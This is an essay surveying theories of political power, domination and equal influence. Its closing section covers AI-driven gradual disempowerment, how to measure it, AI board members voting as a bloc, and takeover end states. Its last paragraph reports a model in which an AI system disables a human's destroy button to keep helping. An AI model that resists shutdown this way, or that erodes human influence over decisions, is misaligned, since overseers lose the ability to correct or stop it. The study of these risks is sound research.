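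Pettit can't answer that people with no common plan have no power, because his sixth premise requires citizens to have the power to resist the state before they have organised. Simpson compares these citizens to holidaymakers on a beach who can save a swimmer by forming a human chain, even though none of them can do it alone and they have not formed the chain yet. If citizens have power over the state in this sense, the villagers also have power over the Dalit. Simpson concludes that we should give up the third premise and accept that freedom depends on other people's civic virtue.

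According to Pettit, Kolodny raises the same objection. If a group can dominate someone merely because it might form, domination is inescapable. Kolodny adds that a people able to check the state could also stop checking it and let it attack someone on the people's behalf.

### Crowds and teams

Ingham and Lovett reply that a group has a power only if its members would in fact act together when each of them wanted the result enough. In their model, two people can stop a third from doing something, but only if both join in. Say that joining in costs each of them 1 and that success is worth 5 to each. One person's payoffs are then:

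| | The other joins in | The other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| She joins in | 4 | −1 |
| She stays out | 0 | 0 |

Each does best to do what she expects the other to do, so there are two equilibria, one where both join in and one where both stay out. In the second, raising the value of success from 5 to 1,000 makes no difference, because anyone who acts alone still achieves nothing and loses 1. Ingham and Lovett call people in this position a mere multitude, which cannot dominate anyone unless it overcomes this problem and becomes a team.

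Whether the villagers dominate the Dalit then depends on what they expect of one another. If they all believe that the others have rejected caste, a villager who privately came to support it would expect no help in enforcing it and would do nothing. The same would be true even if all of them privately came to support it. But if it is common knowledge that people in the region enforce caste rules together, the Dalit is unfree, even if the villagers around him happen to reject caste.

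Citizens can become a team if elections and a habit of protest lead each of them to expect others to join in resisting an abusive official. They can then control officials without every crowd dominating every passer-by, which answers Simpson's charge of impossibility. But Ingham and Lovett also assume that citizens care enough about the rule of law to act, so the official's potential victims still depend on other people's civic virtue, as Simpson says.

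The reply also holds people's expectations fixed while their wishes vary, but expectations can change fast. A single rumour before a riot may convince each neighbour that the others are about to join in.

Pettit similarly distinguishes between a power that an existing agent has and the possibility that an agent with that power might form. He counts only the first as domination and treats the second as a risk, which should worry us only to the extent that it is probable. In his view, the people as a whole can act together only on plans that their constitution provides, such as voting a government out. He borrows a comparison with drivers, who together avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no shared plan for attacking cyclists.

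He gives Kolodny the same answer, that the people have plans for checking the state but no plan for ceasing to check it. The answer is less convincing here, because doing nothing doesn't require a plan. If officials persecute an unpopular family, the check fails as soon as enough citizens separately decide to stay at home.

### Independence and inferiority

The philosophers Christian List and Laura Valentini propose "freedom as independence", which requires that a person be unconstrained across a range of possible circumstances, not only the actual ones. According to Ingham and Lovett, they would rather describe the size and shape of that range than call each choice free or unfree. The slave of a kind master is unconstrained only while his master stays kind, whereas good laws protect a citizen through many more changes in what other people want.

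But List and Valentini count every constraint, including those that come from just laws. In *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, Moen (2023) argues that freedom as independence is impossible because it is an attempt to avoid an unavoidable trade-off. Protection can conflict with the absence of constraints. For example, a law against blocking the road protects a woman's journey whatever her neighbours want, but it also stops her from blocking theirs.

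Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, thinks that talk of domination conflates two concerns, being safe from invasion and not having a social superior. If the slave's main complaint is that he has a superior, neither his actual sensitivity nor W measures it. Pettit replies with the example of Nora and her husband Torvald in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. If inferiority were the whole problem, Nora would need only a husband who was entirely well disposed and perhaps regretted his legal power over her. Such a husband would leave W at 0, and to raise it she would need a change in the law or customs that give him his power.

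### What to vary and what to hold fixed

To measure the slave's influence, we should hold his master's dispositions fixed, including the master's willingness to defer, and let the master respond as he actually would to changes in the slave's preferences. The slave then has full influence over his gardening. If we made security part of the definition of influence, we could not distinguish him from a slave whose master ignores his wishes.

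To measure how secure the slave's influence is, we should vary what the master wants and how far he is willing to defer, because the slave has to rely on these. We should hold fixed the difficulty and penalties the master would face if he interfered, which depend on physical obstacles, the law and other people's actual willingness to enforce it. If we varied that willingness too, nobody's influence would be secure, and we couldn't distinguish a slave from a citizen. But a law that the police ignore adds nothing to the difficulty or penalties, so it should not count as protection.

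A gang or a government can change its aims much as one person can, so we should vary its aims in the same way. When people are not organised, we can count how many of them would have to change their minds to end someone's influence. That number is one for a slave with a single kind master, and also one for a slave with two kind masters and a hostile one. It is two if all three masters are kind. It may be thousands for a citizen with independent courts and neighbours who are used to protesting. How easily those people could coordinate also matters, since two masters who live in the same house can quickly agree to change course.

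## Impact, influence and the ideal of an equal say

A citizen's influence can be secure and still be much smaller than her neighbour's. Many people think democracy requires some kind of equality here, but they disagree about what should be equal.

### Impact and influence

In *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguishes two possible meanings of "political power". A person's impact is the difference she can make on her own, by voting for or choosing one decision over another. Her influence also includes the difference she can make by getting other people to believe, vote or choose as she does.

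In the earlier example, Ruth, Sam and Tom decide by majority, and Tom always votes the way Ruth is inclined. Their votes have equal weight, so they have equal impact, but Ruth has more influence because she also determines how Tom votes. Dworkin's "influence" resembles the causal definition when other people are free to respond. The main difference is that he describes what a person can do, so a persuasive woman who never speaks about politics could still have influence in his sense.

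Dworkin compares power horizontally, between citizens, and vertically, between citizens and officials. Horizontal equality is not enough for democracy, because a dictator's subjects are equal in having no power. Vertical equality of impact is impossible without abolishing representation, since no reform could give every American as much impact on national affairs as a junior member of Congress.

Vertical equality of influence is at least conceivable. Dworkin imagines a Senator X who votes for a tax cut if and only if he believes that most of his constituents want one. His vote has far more impact than any constituent's. But learning that he wants the cut himself raises the probability that he will vote for it no more than learning that any other constituent wants it does.

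This test concerns what an observer should expect, so it can give the wrong result when preferences are correlated. A safer test is how the senator would vote if only his own preference were different.

Equality of impact is also too weak a standard among citizens. It is met even when a government censors one woman's views and lets her neighbour publish his, because each still has one vote.

### Why Dworkin would equalise neither

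Dworkin doesn't think influence should be equal either. For some decisions, such as whether to build a baseball stadium or an ice rink, the right answer depends on how many people want each. For others, such as whether to allow capital punishment, he thinks it does not. On questions like capital punishment, he would rather have officials lead public opinion than obey it.

Among citizens, the ideal seems more attractive because it explains what is wrong with a Rockefeller's influence over politics. But Dworkin offers another explanation, that it is unjust for anyone to be that rich and that political influence helps the rich keep and extend their advantages. To decide between these explanations, he imagines a society where wealth is fairly distributed. Some people there still have more influence than others because they spend more of their money on campaigns, have studied politics, or have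 earned others' trust. If we don't object to their influence, then we didn't object to a Rockefeller's influence merely because it was unequal.

Dworkin also thinks the ideal would spoil political argument by making campaigning "a pointless minuet of deference". A woman who believed a war was unjust would have to stop arguing against it once she had persuaded her share of people.

This is a strong argument against limiting persuasion, but it doesn't show that we should tolerate every other source of unequal influence. Listeners can reject an argument, but they can't reject an extra vote or undo a private meeting with a minister. We could try to equalise people's opportunities to vote and be heard, and accept that some will persuade more people than others.

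### Equal opportunity for influence

Kolodny (2014), in *Rule Over None II*, defends an ideal of this kind. His case for democracy starts from an objection to having other people above us, as in a caste society, rather than from the claim that democracy gives people what they want. He holds that we can relate as social equals only if we have equal opportunity to influence the political decisions that bind us. If a king happened to choose every policy that a subject wanted, she would have success, like the little brother at the cinema, but the king would still be above her.

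Kolodny counts people as having equal influence in voting if they have the same chance of being decisive, assuming that all patterns of other people's votes are equally likely. This chance is essentially the Penrose–Banzhaf index, so belonging to a persistent minority doesn't reduce a person's influence by this test.

Because the ideal concerns opportunity, it allows people to choose not to vote. In *What Is the Point of Political Equality?*, Wodak calls this the orthodox view and says an Australian case made him doubt it. From 1962 to 1983, First Nations citizens could vote in national elections but, unlike other citizens, were not legally required to enrol. This rule did not clearly take away an opportunity, but if it led fewer of them to vote, it reduced their influence as a group.

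On the causal definition, someone who would not vote whichever outcome she preferred has an opportunity to influence the result but no influence over it. This may not be unjust if she simply prefers to spend her time on other things. It is more worrying when a law makes one group less likely to vote than another.

### Equal power as a matter of degree

In 2015 Alvin Goldman proposed that a political system is democratic if its members have substantially equal power. He treats "democratic" as a word like "tall", which applies in degrees and has a threshold that varies with context. A country can therefore be a democracy without perfect equality.

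Goldman also distinguishes conditional from unconditional power. Each member of an eleven-person committee has conditional power, because each can settle a vote only if the other ten split evenly. A dictator's power is unconditional, because he can settle the matter whatever the others do. Equal votes give people equal conditional power, even if some of them always lose.

However, this equality holds only among people with the same role. A legislator can decide whether a bill passes if her colleagues split evenly, while most citizens have power over it only through their choice of legislators. Goldman's threshold allows for some inequality, but the gap between officials and citizens is enormous.

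### The objection from representation

Landa and Pevnick (2018), in *What Role Can Equality Play in the Justification of Representative Democracy?*, argue that this gap is a serious problem for anyone who defends representative democracy on grounds of equality. The president and the 535 members of the US Congress can send armies abroad, raise taxes and make laws that put people in prison, and hardly anyone else will ever have such power.

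Elections alone do not remove the inequality. If citizens elected one person every ten years to rule without any checks, they would not be that person's equals. Ordinary elections also leave officials a lot of leeway, because a voter has one vote to judge years of decisions on many subjects. If her representative is right about hospitals and wrong about taxes, she can't vote against him over taxes without also voting against his hospital policy.

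Landa and Pevnick conclude that equality is a reason to prefer representative democracy to hereditary monarchy, but not clearly to other modern systems, such as one that selects officials by merit. They instead defend representative democracy on the grounds that elections make it easier to remove widely disliked leaders, and that well-designed institutions let independent officials make better-informed decisions. Equality then helps in choosing among representative systems, for example as a reason for one person, one vote and equal access to office.

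### Delegation

Kolodny answered in 2014 that citizens delegate power to their representatives. A client isn't socially inferior to her lawyer just because the lawyer acts for her in court. He suggested several conditions for such delegation, including that the agent is answerable to the principal (the person she acts for), takes direction from the principal's expressed will and serves a short term.

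Ingham (2021), in *Representative Democracy and Social Equality*, replies that delegation is mostly a metaphor here. People who voted for a losing candidate have not delegated anything to the winner, and nobody can choose to have no representative. He compares this to a slave whose owner's will lets the slave choose his next master from a list. The choice does not make the slave the new master's equal.

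In *Must Egalitarians Condemn Representative Democracy?*, Adam Lovett (2021) thinks that Kolodny's conditions point in the right direction but do not explain why delegation makes unequal power acceptable. (He is not Ingham's co-author, Frank Lovett.) Lawyers differ from legislators in other ways that might matter more. They can't pass laws that put their clients in jail, and they face severe penalties if they deliberately act against their clients' interests.

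### Popular control

Lovett's own explanation is that power threatens equality only if it is "independently exercisable", meaning that nobody else controls its use. A lawyer who enters whatever plea her client wants does not have such power over the plea. Lovett suggests that control is a form of causal dependence on preferences. For example, you control whether you go on reading if wanting to read makes you read and wanting to stop makes you stop. This is the causal definition of influence with the added requirement that the outcome match the preference.

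He requires popular control of representatives. If generals controlled the legislators, power would still be unequal. Instead, a group of citizens must control each of the equally powerful representatives, the groups must be of similar size, and each citizen must belong to exactly one. If 1,000 voters controlled one legislator and 100,000 controlled another, each voter in the smaller group would have a larger share of control.

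Lovett denies that popular control would prevent officials from using their expertise. Most people want low unemployment but have no opinion on the right interest rate. They still control the interest rate if it would follow any opinion they formed. Until they form one, officials can set the rate as they think best.

He concludes that popular control is weak in the United States. Among members of Congress from the same party, votes are only weakly associated with how liberal or conservative their districts are. Two senators from the same state vote very differently if they belong to different parties. When new boundaries give a member of Congress different constituents, her votes change only a little.

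The evidence about senators is weaker than it looks because it concerns how they vote, not how their votes change when voters' views change. Suppose voters' views lie on a scale from 0 to 100, and two senators from the same state always vote 20 points to the left and 20 points to the right of its average voter. Their votes are 40 points apart, so at least one of them is a poor match for the state. But both are fully sensitive to its voters, because if the average voter moved by one point, both senators would too.

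Comparisons within a party also leave out an important route for influence, since voters who change their minds can elect the other party. In a close district, a shift of two percentage points might replace the representative with one from the other party. Redistricting provides better evidence of how sitting members respond, because the constituents change while the member stays the same. But as Lovett notes, other things change at the same time, including the session of Congress.

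### Arbitrary power

Ingham measures a person's power by the largest difference her choice of action can make to the probability of an outcome. In a simple vote, this is her chance of being pivotal. He concludes from two imaginary cases that social equality does not require us to equalise power in this sense.

In the first case, armed racists announce that they will beat up a particular voter if he votes. They will not stop him from casting a ballot, and officials will count it like any other, so he has the same power to affect the election as everyone else. But he is certain that the racists will carry out their threat, and everybody expects him to stay at home, so political parties have little reason to care what he thinks.

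In the second, the members of a workers' cooperative appoint one of themselves as manager, and she alone assigns tasks and fills vacancies. At the end of the year, the others review her decisions against published criteria. If she has departed from the criteria, she loses her position and her membership. Everyone therefore expects her to give a coveted job to the best-qualified person, even if a friend of hers wants it. She has more power than her colleagues, but it gives them no reason to flatter her.

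Ingham concludes that people need equal arbitrary power. Someone's power is arbitrary unless the constraints on her lead everyone to expect her to use it regardless of her own feelings, values and interests. If the cooperative's review were lax, workers who wanted promotion would have to learn the manager's tastes and avoid offending her. Because they would all know this, her social status would rise.

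In both cases, a person could change the outcome by acting differently but has no influence over it. The persecuted voter would stay at home whichever candidate he preferred, and the manager would appoint the same person whichever friend she preferred, so their preferences do not affect the outcome. Arbitrary power is therefore close to influence under the causal definition, with an added condition about what people expect. It can also come in degrees, depending on how far people expect an official's personal preferences to affect her decisions.

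In Ingham's ideal democracy, officials have no arbitrary power and all voters have the same amount. He can therefore object to laws that make voting harder for some groups. For example, he cites research on a Texas law that accepted gun permits as identification at the polls but not social service cards, which black and Latino voters more often hold.

Ingham thinks his standard allows representatives to act as trustees, who follow their sincere judgement of the public interest, but this is doubtful. Two honest trustees may disagree about building a prison because one puts more weight on safety and the other on liberty. If a trustee would have decided differently with different values, her decision depends on her own ranking of the outcomes, and other people have an incentive to learn what she values. The same incentive made the manager's power arbitrary when the review was lax. Strong incentives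 to be sincere can prevent favours to friends, but they do not remove this kind of influence.

### The exchange over *The Pecking Order*

Kolodny revised his theory in his 2023 book *The Pecking Order*. Sharp (2023) explains in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?* that Kolodny's book lists "tempering factors" that make a difference in power less objectionable. One is Equal Influence, which requires that everyone subject to a power have as much opportunity as anyone else for informed, autonomous influence over its use. If the people as a whole control officials, and each person has an equal say in what the people decide, then equality at the top of the hierarchy tempers inequality lower down.

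Sharp is doubtful that the people really are at the top. Politicians and voters influence each other, and a candidate who changes her platform to win votes has not put voters in charge by doing so. He also suggests that lotteries, referendums and rotation in office could help reduce hierarchy, alongside elections or instead of them.

Bistagnino (2025), in *Rescuing Democratic Representation From Equal Influence*, objects to Kolodny's requirement that citizens direct what officials do as well as choose them. She thinks this requirement leaves too little room for voters and representatives to change each other's minds. It also seems to exclude representatives who anticipate what voters will want, follow their own judgement, or speak for people outside their districts.

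Bistagnino then poses a dilemma. If democratic representation requires Equal Influence, these other forms of representation are not democratic. If it is enough for officials' power to serve the public interest, the same reasoning could justify rule by unelected experts.

In his reply, Kolodny accepts more kinds of representation than Bistagnino expected. On his view, representatives must try to carry out something that counts as the people's will, but this could be the will that voters will predictably express at the next election. Representatives may also try to change voters' minds with rational arguments. If they fail and go ahead anyway, their decision may be right, but it is not democratic, because an autocrat could also encourage lively public discussion and then ignore it.

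He answers the dilemma with two thresholds of power. Flight attendants and professors pass the first, so their power over other people must serve impersonal reasons and leave them no more discretion than those reasons require. At least the higher levels of the state also pass the second, above which Equal Influence is necessary too. This blocks the argument for rule by experts, but it leaves hard cases in between, such as central bankers.

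Kolodny's concession about the next election is harder to reconcile with equal influence. Like the legislator who had to vote on pensions, a representative may correctly forecast what voters want even if they have no influence over her vote.

### What a measure should equalise

Suppose a town's 101 residents elect one of themselves as mayor, and she alone sets the speed limit. Let v be the median of all 101 ideal points, m the mayor's own ideal point and g the weight, from 0 to 1, that she gives to the median. The limit is

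x = g × v + (1 − g) × m

If the ideal points are independent and come from the same distribution, each resident has a 1/101 chance of being the median. An ordinary resident's expected sensitivity is then g/101. The mayor's is g/101 + (1 − g), because her ideal point affects the limit both through the median and directly.

| Weight on the median (g) | Ordinary resident's sensitivity | Mayor's sensitivity |
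|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.208 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The mayor has far more impact than anyone else in every row, since only she can set the limit. In the top row she is like Senator X, and her preference counts no more than any other resident's. The residents have equal votes for mayor in every row, so a measure based only on the election would not distinguish between the rows.

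Lovett and Ingham would both want g to be as high as possible, Lovett so that the residents control the mayor and Ingham so that the mayor's own wishes don't matter. Landa and Pevnick could accept a lower g if the mayor knew more than the residents about road safety, provided that everyone had one vote and an equal opportunity to become mayor. Dworkin might agree, to the extent that the right limit depends on safety and not on how many people want it.

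Exact equality is very demanding. When g is 0.8, the mayor has 26 times as much influence as an ordinary resident. Reducing this to twice as much would require a g of about 0.99. In a country of 100 million voters, the same ratio would require the official's own wishes to have a weight of only about one in 100 million. It is more realistic to ask how large 1 − g is than to require officials and citizens to have equal influence.

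Reducing the mayor's personal influence does not always give the residents more. Suppose the courts force her to set the limit solely by the accident statistics, and neither she nor the residents can change this rule. The limit's sensitivity to each person's preferences is then 0. This arrangement meets Ingham's standard, because nobody has arbitrary power over the limit, but not Lovett's, because the residents have no control over it. For the residents to have an equal say, their preferences must affect the limit, and must do so equally.

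## The joint influence of humans when AI systems take part in decisions

Everyone could have an equal say and still have very little influence if decisions came to depend mostly on AI systems. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen step by step, without any AI system seizing power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, cultures and states broadly serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and these systems need human work. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and content. If AI systems could do the work instead, governments and companies would lose this second reason to care what people want. Competition would push them to switch, because those that kept relying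 on people would fall behind.

Suppose that for every €1 million more that a city's residents want to spend on clinics, the council spends €0.3 million more because councillors fear losing votes, and another €0.5 million because they fear losing tax revenue if unhappy workers move away. The sensitivity of spending to residents' preferences is then 0.8. If AI companies came to pay nearly all the city's taxes, the second fear would fade and the sensitivity would fall towards 0.3, although the residents would have the same votes as before.

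Kulveit and his colleagues also expect voting to have less effect as politicians turn to AI systems to write and interpret laws that few citizens can understand. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise warns that people could keep their formal authority after losing effective influence.

The closest thing to evidence is a comparison with rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and tend to depend less on their citizens. But these states differ from others in many ways besides their income. The comparison is also little help in estimating how far sensitivity would fall in a country where leaders already have to win elections.

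Kulveit and his colleagues use "alignment" to mean how well a system satisfies what people want, which is success rather than influence. In one of their scenarios, a state run largely by AI systems has less crime and better public services, but its citizens can hardly affect what it does. They call this relative disempowerment and count the citizens' lack of influence as a loss.

### Measuring influence or AI use

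They propose a range of indicators for tracking the problem. The second column of the table gives what each would mainly measure.

| Indicator | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | People's economic leverage |
| AI's share of GDP | AI use |
| Share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make | AI use |
| Amount that AI systems spend without supervision | AI use |
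| Distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Economic leverage |
| Share of popular content that humans mainly create | AI use |
| Number and depth of relationships between people and AI systems | AI use |
| Changes in how culture spreads | AI's role in culture |
| AI systems' ability to persuade people | Possible effects on preferences |
| Complexity of legislation | Whether people can understand the law |
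| Role of AI in courts, policymaking and security | AI use |
| Effectiveness of democratic mechanisms in changing outcomes | Sensitivity to preferences |

Only the last indicator is directly about sensitivity, and it is the vaguest. To measure it, researchers would have to estimate how strongly policy responds to public opinion and whether that response shrinks as governments use more AI. Leverage can give people influence, so a fall in labour's share of GDP might be an early warning, but it would not show that influence had fallen.

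The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* raises the same problem. People who use AI to write all their code are not necessarily disempowered. A programmer whose AI assistant builds exactly the app she describes, and would have built a different one if she had wanted it, has lost no influence over the app. She may have gained some if she couldn't have built it herself. Kulveit and his colleagues list how to distinguish helpful uses of AI from lost human influence as an open research question.

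The post suggests adding interviews, people's own reports, and checks on whether people can predict what a system will do. It also suggests testing for rubber-stamping by sending a human overseer decisions that she ought to reject. Suppose a loan officer reviews an AI system's decisions, and researchers slip in ten loans that break her lending policy. If she rejects only two, her preferences affect about a fifth of such decisions, unless the system itself takes her preferences into account. One reply to the post adds that overseers may spot a mistake and do nothing, for example because they fear liability.

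RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, suggests watching how often humans override AI recommendations. But the override rate, like a count of a president's vetoes, doesn't measure how much influence a person has. A manager who never overrides the system may be approving its recommendations without scrutiny, or the system may have learned exactly what she wants. To tell these cases apart, we need to know whether the system's recommendations would change if she wanted something else.

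Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) comes closer to the problem because it examines how often the AI model Claude undermined users' own judgement about their beliefs, values or actions in 1.5 million conversations, rather than how much they used it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), the paper on the same study, suggests how such effects could spread. Teams of people and AI assistants may outcompete people working alone because the teams are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well. Human influence over important work could then shrink before AI systems replaced anyone.

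### Decisive coalitions

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose metrics for many kinds of group decision. They use social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine their members' preferences, and their central concept is the decisive coalition. *Arrow’s theorem, ultrafilters* (2023) gives the economist Kenneth Arrow's definition: a set of people is decisive if, whenever all of them prefer y to x, so does the group. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

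Moon and Boudreaux would track three things:

- how decisive coalitions are distributed
- how many members the minimal coalitions have
- who those members are, and in particular how many are human.

They also describe three ways AI could reduce human agency. Humans may lose their roles in decisions, AI systems may gain a say of their own, or AI systems may control the agenda by shaping which options humans see.

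A coalition is decisive if it can guarantee a result however everyone else votes. If it can guarantee either result, it has as much joint influence as possible, because the result always changes when all its members switch from no to yes. A group that isn't decisive can still have joint influence over a particular decision, depending on how the others vote. For example, when seven people split 4–3 in a majority vote, nobody is decisive alone. But each of the four winners is pivotal, because the result would change if that person switched sides.

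### A board of three humans and four AI systems

Suppose a company's board has seven members, three humans and four AI systems, and decides by majority. Any four members form a minimal decisive coalition, and 34 of the 35 such coalitions include at least one human. The humans' joint influence still depends on how the AI systems vote. The table shows this for the case where all three humans change their votes from no to yes.

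| How the AI systems vote | Chance of passing if the humans want no | Chance of passing if the humans want yes | Humans' joint influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each tosses its own fair coin | 1/16 | 15/16 | 0.875 |
| One fair coin decides all four votes | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| All four follow the majority of the humans | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, a proposal that all the humans oppose passes only if all four coins come up yes. If all the humans support it, it fails only if all four come up no. In the second row, the AI systems always form a majority by themselves, so the humans never change the outcome. The seats, the voting rule and the 35 minimal coalitions are the same in every row.

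Real AI systems would probably fall between the first two rows. Four copies of one model that read the same documents may often vote alike. If they vote as a block on half of all proposals and independently on the rest, the humans' joint influence is about 0.44.

We could detect the block with the coalition metrics if we counted it as a single member with four votes. It would then be decisive alone and the board's only minimal coalition. But we can't tell from the company's charter whether the four AI systems act as one member, so we would have to test how their votes vary together.

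In the last row, the humans have more joint influence than in the first, even though they are still outnumbered. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) studies a similar possibility by modelling a deployed AI system as a social choice function, a rule that turns many people's preferences into a decision. Who has influence depends on whose preferences the system follows. If the four AI members voted as the company's customers wanted, the customers would have a lot of influence, and the humans on the board would have none whenever the customers agreed. If the systems voted as their developer wanted, one person would control the company. If only the systems' own dispositions made them follow anyone's preferences, that influence would be no more secure than a slave's influence over a kind master.

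Moon and Boudreaux recommend considering a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes decisions. Suppose a proposal now needs four yes votes, including at least one from a human. If the AI systems vote as a bloc, the humans can stop a proposal that the bloc supports, but they still can't pass one that it opposes. The humans' joint influence rises from 0 to 0.5. This rule works well when the main danger is a harmful action, but it is much less useful when the main danger is inaction.

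### Agenda control and the end state

Humans can lose influence even if they keep every vote. Suppose a town has ten possible sites for a school, an AI system shortlists two, and three human councillors choose between them. Any two councillors are decisive between the shortlisted sites. But if the shortlist doesn't depend on the councillors' preferences, and each of the ten sites is equally likely to be their shared favourite, they can choose that favourite only one time in five.

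If the system always included the councillors' favourite site, the shortlist wouldn't reduce their influence. Counting the options they see wouldn't tell us whether it does, since the shortlist has two sites either way. We would have to change what the councillors want and check whether the shortlist changes.

In Moon and Boudreaux's model, the erosion of human agency ends when a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A dictatorship is the simplest example. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters* explains that Kirman and Sondermann studied rules that satisfy two of Arrow's conditions, unanimity and independence. Such a rule is dictatorial if and only if its decisive coalitions are exactly the groups that include one particular person.

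However, a single minimal coalition does not always mean that humans have lost influence. If three people can act only when they all agree, they form the only minimal coalition, but no AI system is involved and none of them is a dictator. Who is in the coalition therefore matters as much as whether it is the only one.

Boudreaux told RAND that the end state could be hard to reverse because the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI systems from so many institutions would be costly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and will never have a realistic way to regain it.

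Whether people can restore their influence may also depend on their preferences. On the board with the block of AI systems, the humans have no influence over this year's proposals. But if human shareholders can remove the AI members at the annual meeting, and would do so if they came to dislike the block's decisions, people still have influence over what the company does next year. If only the board can remove its members, the block also decides whether any are removed.

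### Relying on an AI adviser

An AI system can also affect decisions just by giving advice that people follow. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an AI assistant for driving directions. The assistant is usually right, so she stops checking, and a year later she can't work out the route alone. Her goals haven't changed, but she has lost the habit of overruling it.

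In Oberman's model, a person follows the advice a fraction ε of the time and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. This reliance changes from one round to the next:

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η measures how much the adviser's messages build reliance, and δ measures how fast reliance fades. If η is 0.1, δ is 0.02 and she starts with no reliance, she follows the advice about 60% of the time after ten rounds, and this share eventually approaches 83%.

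Oberman defines a person's power as the value she can guarantee herself whatever the adviser says. Suppose that in each round she can do a valuable task, worth 1, or an easier one, worth 0, and would always choose the valuable task if left alone. If she follows the advice 80% of the time, an adviser who always recommended the easier task would leave her with 0.2 per round on average, so that is all she can guarantee.

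He also defines a loss index, which compares what she could originally have attained alone with what she can attain now. It has three parts:

loss = displacement + channel − benevolence

Displacement is the drop since the start in what she could attain alone. The channel term is the difference between what she could now attain alone and what she can guarantee given her reliance. The benevolence term is a credit for how much better the actual adviser treats her than the worst possible adviser would. The table gives the index for three cases in which she relies on the advice 80% of the time. In the third, earlier bad advice has cut the value of the task from 1 to 0.7.

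| Adviser | Displacement | Channel | Benevolence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recommends the valuable task | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Always recommends the easier task | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Gave bad advice before, but now recommends the valuable task | 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.3 |

Sensitivity to her preferences can miss two of these things. If the adviser in the first row learns what she wants and always recommends it, what she does depends fully on her preference, but she can still guarantee only 0.2. Oberman connects this worst-case standard with Pettit's idea of non-domination. In the third row, her current choices may also be fully sensitive to what she wants, but earlier advice has left her with worse options.

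However, the total can hide her dependence. The first adviser's loss index is 0 because good advice cancels the channel term, so the total partly measures success. We should look at the channel term separately to see how exposed she is.

The model also leaves out some ways advice works. Someone might hear a recommended turn, infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route, in which case the advice has helped her make her own plan. Oberman leaves for future work the possibility that an adviser changes what a person wants, which is also a problem for measures of preference sensitivity.

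### The ability to attain many goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a person's power by how many different goals she could attain. For each possible goal, they estimate the probability that she would attain it if she had that goal, with a discount for delay. They raise each of these figures to a power, for which they suggest 2, add up the results and take the logarithm:

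power = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + …)

where C₁ is the figure for the first goal, C₂ for the second, and so on. Someone who can choose among k goals and be sure of attaining any of them has log₂ k bits of power.

Suppose a traveller can ask an AI assistant to book any of eight destinations. If it always books the right one, she has 3 bits. If its menus are so confusing that she gets the destination she wants only half the time, she has log₂(8 × ¼), or 1 bit, the same as if she could reliably choose between two. (These figures ignore delay.)

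Preference sensitivity can miss the loss of options that nobody is currently considering. If the assistant stops offering six of the eight destinations, a traveller wavering between the other two still has full influence over which of them she visits. By Heitzig and Potham's measure, her power has fallen from 3 bits to 1. Preference sensitivity would reflect this loss only if we considered a wide enough range of changes in what she wants.

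Heitzig and Potham's measure also allows for people's mistakes, unlike an older measure called "empowerment", which is the channel capacity between a person's actions and what happens next. The forum post on disempowerment describes an AI that hands someone a remote control to the universe without explaining the buttons. She has a great deal of empowerment because each button does something different. But she can attain any particular goal only by luck, so she has very little power by their measure.

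An AI system can calculate this measure from a list of possible goals and a model of how people would behave if they had each one, without knowing what they actually want. If the list is fixed, the system can't raise someone's score just by persuading her to want what she would have gotten anyway. But the score depends heavily on which goals are on the list. Like other measures in bits, it also ignores how much is at stake.

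The measure also takes the AI system's actual behaviour as given. A person who can attain many goals only because the system helps her scores as highly as someone who can attain them alone, whereas Oberman's worst case would distinguish them. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a system could reduce people's dependence on its help by planning as if it might one day start acting at random or even minimising their power.

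They propose that AI systems increase this measure, but one of their results shows that it can be high even when a person has no influence over a particular decision. In their model, a person can pause an AI system or destroy it, and the system can disable either button. The system usually leaves the pause button working, unless a pause is too likely or would deprive the person of too much help. But it usually disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help permanently. The person can then attain more goals than she could without the system, but whether it continues to exist no longer depends on what she wants.
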